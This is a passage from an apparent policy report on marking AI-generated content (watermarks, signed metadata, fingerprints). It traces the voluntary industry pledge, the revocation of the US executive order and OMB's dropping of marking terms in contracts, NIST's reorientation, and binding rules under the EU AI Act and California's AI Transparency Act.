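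There is less evidence about platforms. Young and colleagues show how five platforms displayed one picture, which Microsoft Designer had made and signed in February 2026. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, automatically showed the Content Credentials symbol, which users could select for details. In the examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, an AI label appeared after the person posting chose to disclose the use of AI. Viewers of the same signed file could therefore get quite different information, some of which depended on the poster's honesty, though one picture can't establish how often platforms label AI content.

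### Microsoft's comparison of the methods

Young and colleagues compare signed metadata, invisible watermarks and fingerprints to find which combination gives a checker an answer it can safely show to the public. A fingerprint here is a short code computed from a picture's general appearance, so slightly altered copies still match, which they would not with the exact hash inside signed metadata. The company keeps the codes in a database and adds nothing to the picture.

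They assume favourable conditions. The company generates and signs the content on its own secure servers, applies all three methods and keeps databases that link each watermark and fingerprint to the signed record. A checker then looks for the three in turn. Each can succeed, fail or produce a conflicting result, and the team lists 60 possible combinations. It has high confidence in 20 of them, all of which follow one of two routes:

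1. The signed record is still attached, its signature is valid and its hash matches the file. This accounts for 16 of the 20 combinations.
2. The attached record is missing or doesn't match, but the watermark contains an identifier that leads the checker to a stored copy of the record, and the hash in that copy matches the file. This accounts for the other four.

Suppose a news site removes the metadata from an AI-generated picture but doesn't change the pixels. The checker finds no record in the file, so it reads the watermark's identifier from the pixels, retrieves the stored copy of the record and uses the hash to confirm that the picture is the one the company signed. If the site also shrinks the picture, the hash no longer matches. The watermark may still point to the right record, but the checker can't rule out a more serious change, so its confidence falls to low.

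The figure of 20 in 60 is a count of logical possibilities, not a success rate. Young and colleagues expect most files to produce no usable result until C2PA is more common. Their definition of high confidence also favours signed metadata, since only an exact hash can prove that a file is unchanged. Microsoft co-founded C2PA and has an interest in that conclusion. But they are right that a watermark alone can't prove a picture is unchanged, because a detector can still find the watermark after someone has altered the picture.

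Fingerprints are impractical as a third option. Different pictures can produce the same code, so a person has to review possible matches, and the databases are expensive to maintain. The team recommends fingerprints for investigators in high-risk cases.

Like NIST, the team advises combining signed metadata with a watermark, and it would show the public only high-confidence results. To explain this caution, it gives the example of someone using an AI tool to make a trivial edit to a genuine news photograph. The tool correctly records that AI was involved, but a checker that reads only the watermark may label the whole photograph as AI-generated, and people may dismiss a real event as fake. A checker that retrieves the full record can show the original and the small area that changed.

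The companies promised tools for checking content, but Young and colleagues warn, as NIST had, that a public watermark detector can help attackers. They want extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before anyone releases one. In an internal analysis of harms to society and to companies, Microsoft expected each of the three methods to do little against some kinds of harm, even after wide adoption.

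### Is marking without standards worth having?

Nemecek and colleagues argue that it is not enough, and that it may do harm by standing in for real oversight. In their view, governments have assumed that watermarks are robust, that outsiders can detect them and that companies will adopt them voluntarily. They think all three assumptions are weak. (They also describe the order as mandating "state-of-the-art" provenance tools, which is too strong, because it asked agencies for studies and guidance. Their argument doesn't depend on this.)

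The argument is mainly about incentives. A company improves its reputation by announcing a watermark, whether or not the watermark works well. Making it work well and letting others verify that costs money and carries risks. Even a restricted detector needs secure systems for managing keys and access. A company that marks its output also risks losing users to rivals that don't, which fits OpenAI's reported decision about ChatGPT. The cheapest way to satisfy the wording of the pledge is therefore a proprietary watermark that nobody else can test.

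Nemecek and colleagues propose a remedy with three layers. First, developers would submit their watermarks to a shared set of tests, covering ordinary changes and deliberate attacks, and the scores would go into a public register. Second, independent auditors would test the deployed systems without seeing the companies' code or keys. Third, regulators would enforce the requirements. NIST would certify the results, but a faster-moving consortium would develop the tests. Fábrega and colleagues argue more mildly that the current variety of methods makes them hard to use together, and that policy could encourage both common standards and independent assessment.

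There is still a reasonable case for partial marking. Many people who make AI pictures do not want to deceive anyone, and a mark lets the next viewer learn where a picture came from without asking. A valid signed record is useful when a checker finds one, even if many other pictures have none. Voluntary schemes also let companies try different methods, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and a standard written too early could lock in a poor one. Young and colleagues propose that governments require the methods that are ready now and raise the requirements as research improves.

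This defence works only when the checker finds a mark. Suppose the 50 generators in the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues each made the same number of pictures, every adequate mark survived, and one tool could read them all. The tool would still find no adequate mark on 62% of the pictures. The real share depends on how many pictures each generator makes, and may be lower if the most popular ones mark their output. Either way, a viewer could not treat a missing mark as evidence that a photograph is real.

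Google and Meta could each keep their own watermarking method and still submit it to the same compression, cropping and forgery tests. The public record on the pledge contains no such comparison, so an outsider can tell that both companies have a watermark, but not which is more robust or whether either could reasonably be called "robust".

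## What happened after the order was revoked in January 2025?

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda he revoked in Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). The reasons given in the new order concern diversity programmes, the border and climate regulation, and do not mention AI.

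Trump explained his AI policy three days later in Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025). The order describes some existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation and calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The new policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

Revoking an executive order ends its instructions but does not automatically cancel what agencies have already done under it, so both of Trump's orders started reviews. Order 14148 assigned its review to the president's domestic and economic policy councils. Section 5 of Order 14179 required his science adviser, his adviser on AI and crypto, and his national security adviser to look immediately for any action under the old order that might conflict with the new policy. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed.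 Until they could do so, they had to grant whatever exemptions the old rules permitted.

Neither review covered the companies' promises, which were not government actions. The first seven companies had made theirs three months before Biden signed his order. The FTC's power over deceptive business practices comes from a statute, so the revocation did not change that route to enforcing the promises.

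AI 100-4 had little in it to repeal, since it bound nobody. NIST still listed it in its publications catalogue in July 2026.

### The unfinished steps in Section 4.5

The revocation had more effect on the work that was supposed to follow the report. The later deadlines all ran from Commerce's report to OMB, which was due on 26 June 2024. The November date on AI 100-4 does not show when that report reached OMB, because NIST's web page *Synthetic Content* (2023) describes the agency's work only as a contribution to the Secretary's report. The table gives the deadlines that would apply if Commerce reported on time and if it waited until NIST approved the final AI 100-4.

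| Step | Commerce reported on time | Commerce waited for the final AI 100-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Commerce's report to OMB | 26 June 2024 | 18 November 2024 |
| (b) Commerce's guidance on tools | 23 December 2024 | 17 May 2025 |
| (c) OMB's instructions to agencies | 21 June 2025 | 13 November 2025 |
| (d) Possible change to purchasing rules | No deadline | No deadline |

Commerce's guidance was due four weeks before the revocation if the department submitted its report on time, or almost four months after the revocation if it waited. Either way, the revocation ended OMB's duty to instruct agencies before the deadline for doing so.

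Agencies may still sign their own photographs and videos, because the revocation did not forbid it. But without common instructions, one department may sign its videos while another doesn't, so viewers can infer very little from a missing signature.

### Marking as a condition of federal contracts

The strongest federal marking requirement came from Section 10.1 of the order, which dealt with the government's own use of AI. OMB issued its general guidance to agencies on 28 March 2024, the last day the order allowed. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, "encouraged" agencies to include certain terms in contracts for generative AI. One was that models should be able to reliably label their content as AI-made or establish its provenance, where appropriate and technically feasible. Unlike the pledge, this wording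 did not exclude text.

Six months later, in a memorandum on buying AI, M-24-18, OMB (2024) made marking compulsory in contracts for "general use enterprise-wide" generative AI, meaning broadly capable systems that an agency buys for general purposes and for more than one of its divisions. The agency had to require the vendor to mark any audio, image or video output that people could not readily tell from reality. The mark had to identify the output as AI-generated, attribute it to the specific model and link it to other information about its origin or history. Vendors could use watermarks, signed metadata or another technique.

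Suppose an agency bought an assistant for all its staff, and an employee used it to make a realistic picture of a flooded town for a training exercise. Under these terms, the picture would have carried a mark identifying the model, which might have helped if somebody later posted it online as news. If the agency had instead bought a tool just for making training pictures, OMB would only have "strongly encouraged" the same terms.

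This requirement covered much the same material as the pledge but had fewer gaps. It applied to any system the agency was buying, whether or not the model was more powerful than the industry frontier. A vendor that failed to mark its output would also have breached its contract with the agency. In a footnote, OMB referred agencies to the draft of AI 100-4 and advised them to use marks robust against both ordinary changes, such as cropping, and "relevant attacks". The pledge did not define "robust", so it is unclear whether it covered attacks. But OMB set no test or minimum score, so each agency would have had to decide what was good enough.

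Order 14179 gave OMB 60 days, until 24 March 2025, to revise both memoranda as necessary. OMB replaced them on 3 April. M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), replaced the general guidance. M-25-22, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), replaced the purchasing rules. OMB does not ask agencies or vendors to mark AI output in either memorandum. The word "provenance" still appears in M-25-21, but it refers to the origin of data, such as training data. In M-25-22, OMB asks agencies to consider requiring contractors to disclose when they use AI to carry out a contract, which would inform the agency but would not mark the content.

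OMB dropped the watermarking term along with the rest of its special terms for generative AI, including those on filtering out child sexual abuse material and documenting red-teaming. It kept many of the terms that protect an agency as a customer. For example, vendors still may not use an agency's non-public data to train commercial models without the agency's consent, and contracts must still protect the agency from becoming dependent on one supplier. Members of the public who later came across the output would have gained most from the watermarking term.

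M-25-21 also advised each agency to write a generative AI policy with "adequate safeguards" by the end of 2025. An agency could have included a labelling rule in that policy, but OMB did not ask for one.

When the White House (2025) announced the new memoranda, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer said that agencies had fallen behind in adopting AI, largely because of "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". This is a reasonable objection to parts of M-24-18, which contained more than 20 pages of requirements and advice, but a weaker reason for ending the work under Section 4.5, which required nothing of companies. Even requiring marks in contracts would probably have added little to the largest vendors' costs, because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had all published evidence by then that they marked some of their images. A large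 customer that insisted on robust marks could also have asked for test results, which are missing from the public record on the pledge.

### New priorities at NIST

Synthetic content had been one of the first concerns of the US AI Safety Institute, the body within NIST that announced AI 100-4. In March 2024 its director, Elizabeth Kelly, described the subject as a focus of the institute's work, according to Nextgov's *NIST’s new AI safety institute to focus on synthetic content, international outreach* (2024). That October the institute asked researchers which risks it should study and where money and staff would help most. NIST expressed special interest in the risks that AI 100-4 describes, so the institute evidently expected to build on the report.

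By February 2025 the institute's future was in doubt. Fortune (2025) noted that gutting it would fit Trump's dislike of his predecessor's policies but not sit well with the views of his new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI at his confirmation hearing. In April, *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that the instruction to remove "ideological bias" from AI had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners, and raised the question of whether Republican priorities would shape how NIST studies and evaluates powerful AI systems. The administration maintained that it was removing bias that already existed.

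The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. On 29 May 2026 NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of the AI Safety Consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that had advised on measurement standards since 2024. According to The National (2026), NIST said the new name reflected "newly expanded goals", which include AI innovation and adoption.

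The renamed consortium has six task groups, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. They cover testing AI systems, the risks and effects of AI, the science of measuring it, the biases and weaknesses of generative tools, the cards that document a system, and security against chemical and biological threats. None is named for provenance or synthetic content. Watermark tests could still fit under testing or risks, so the list suggests that the work became a lower priority but doesn't prove that it stopped. The list is also hard to compare with the consortium's earlier work. The consortium had grown to about 280 members, but FedScoop notes that NIST had not published records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments.

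NIST attributed the consortium's new direction to the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan treated deepfakes mainly as a problem for courts. It proposed that NIST consider turning Guardians of Forensic Evidence, a programme for evaluating deepfake detection, into a formal guideline with a voluntary benchmark. It also proposed that the Justice Department advise agencies to explore a standard for suspected deepfakes in their hearings, similar to one a federal committee was considering for the courts.

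These measures could help a judge decide whether to admit a disputed recording. They are much less help to the older person Biden had in mind, who has to decide during a phone call whether a relative really needs money.

### Binding duties in Europe and California

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act now requires providers, the companies that put AI systems on the EU market, to mark the output of generative AI. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) explains that the marks must be machine-readable so that software can detect synthetic audio, images, video and text as AI-generated.

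Providers had to mark the output of any system they launched on the European market after 2 August 2026 from its first day. For systems already on the market before 2 August, the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to EU digital law, extended the deadline to 2 December 2026. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could therefore be fined up to €3 billion.

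The EU's duty covers much that the pledge leaves out. The pledge never applied to a generator as old as DALL-E 2, but any such system still on the European market now has to mark its pictures. The EU's duty also covers text, such as a chatbot's essay. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic set out how it would mark text from its Claude models. The pledge had not required this of Anthropic, which received a full score on it by default because its main models made no pictures or sound.

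According to Uuk, experts rejected some people's objection that watermarking would make AI writing worse. But a legal duty does not remove the limits that NIST described for short or predictable text.

Ball objects that a provider can comply fully with the European rule, Article 50(2), while a person who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark, because most people cannot use the detectors. Article 50 also requires deployers, the organisations and professionals who use AI systems, to disclose deepfakes. This covers a business that publishes the picture but not a friend who forwards it, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal use.

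California's AI Transparency Act, adopted in 2024 as Senate Bill 942, is closer to the pledge. It covers generative systems with more than a million monthly users and applies to images, video and audio, but not text. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure in this content, let users add a visible one, and give the public a free tool for checking whether the provider's system made a piece of content. The pledge let companies decide who could use such tools. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day of a violation counts separately.

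In October 2025 California amended its Act to postpone these duties to 2 August 2026. The amendment also gave duties to large online platforms from 2027 and to makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. That order made opposition to such laws federal policy, but it did not suspend California's Act, since a president cannot repeal a state law.

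### Has the pledge expired?

The companies said in 2023 that they intended their commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. If foreign law counts, a company could argue that its promise to mark pictures and sound lapsed in August 2026, when Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to apply, or at the latest in December.

There are good reasons to doubt this. The companies made the promise to the American government, and Article 50 does not protect an American who receives a fake recording made with a product not offered in Europe. The expiry clause also covers all eight commitments together, while Article 50 deals with the subject of only one. Even on marking, Article 50 matches the promise only in part, because the companies also promised tools for checking content. California's Act does require such tools, but it is the law of a single state.

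No court or auditor is responsible for deciding when the pledge ends. The end date would probably matter only if the FTC accused a company of breaking the pledge and the company replied that the pledge had expired. It would matter much less if companies used the same marks everywhere. A company that already marks its images for European customers may find it simpler to mark them for everyone. If it turns marking off elsewhere, its 2023 pledge will matter most to American users outside California.
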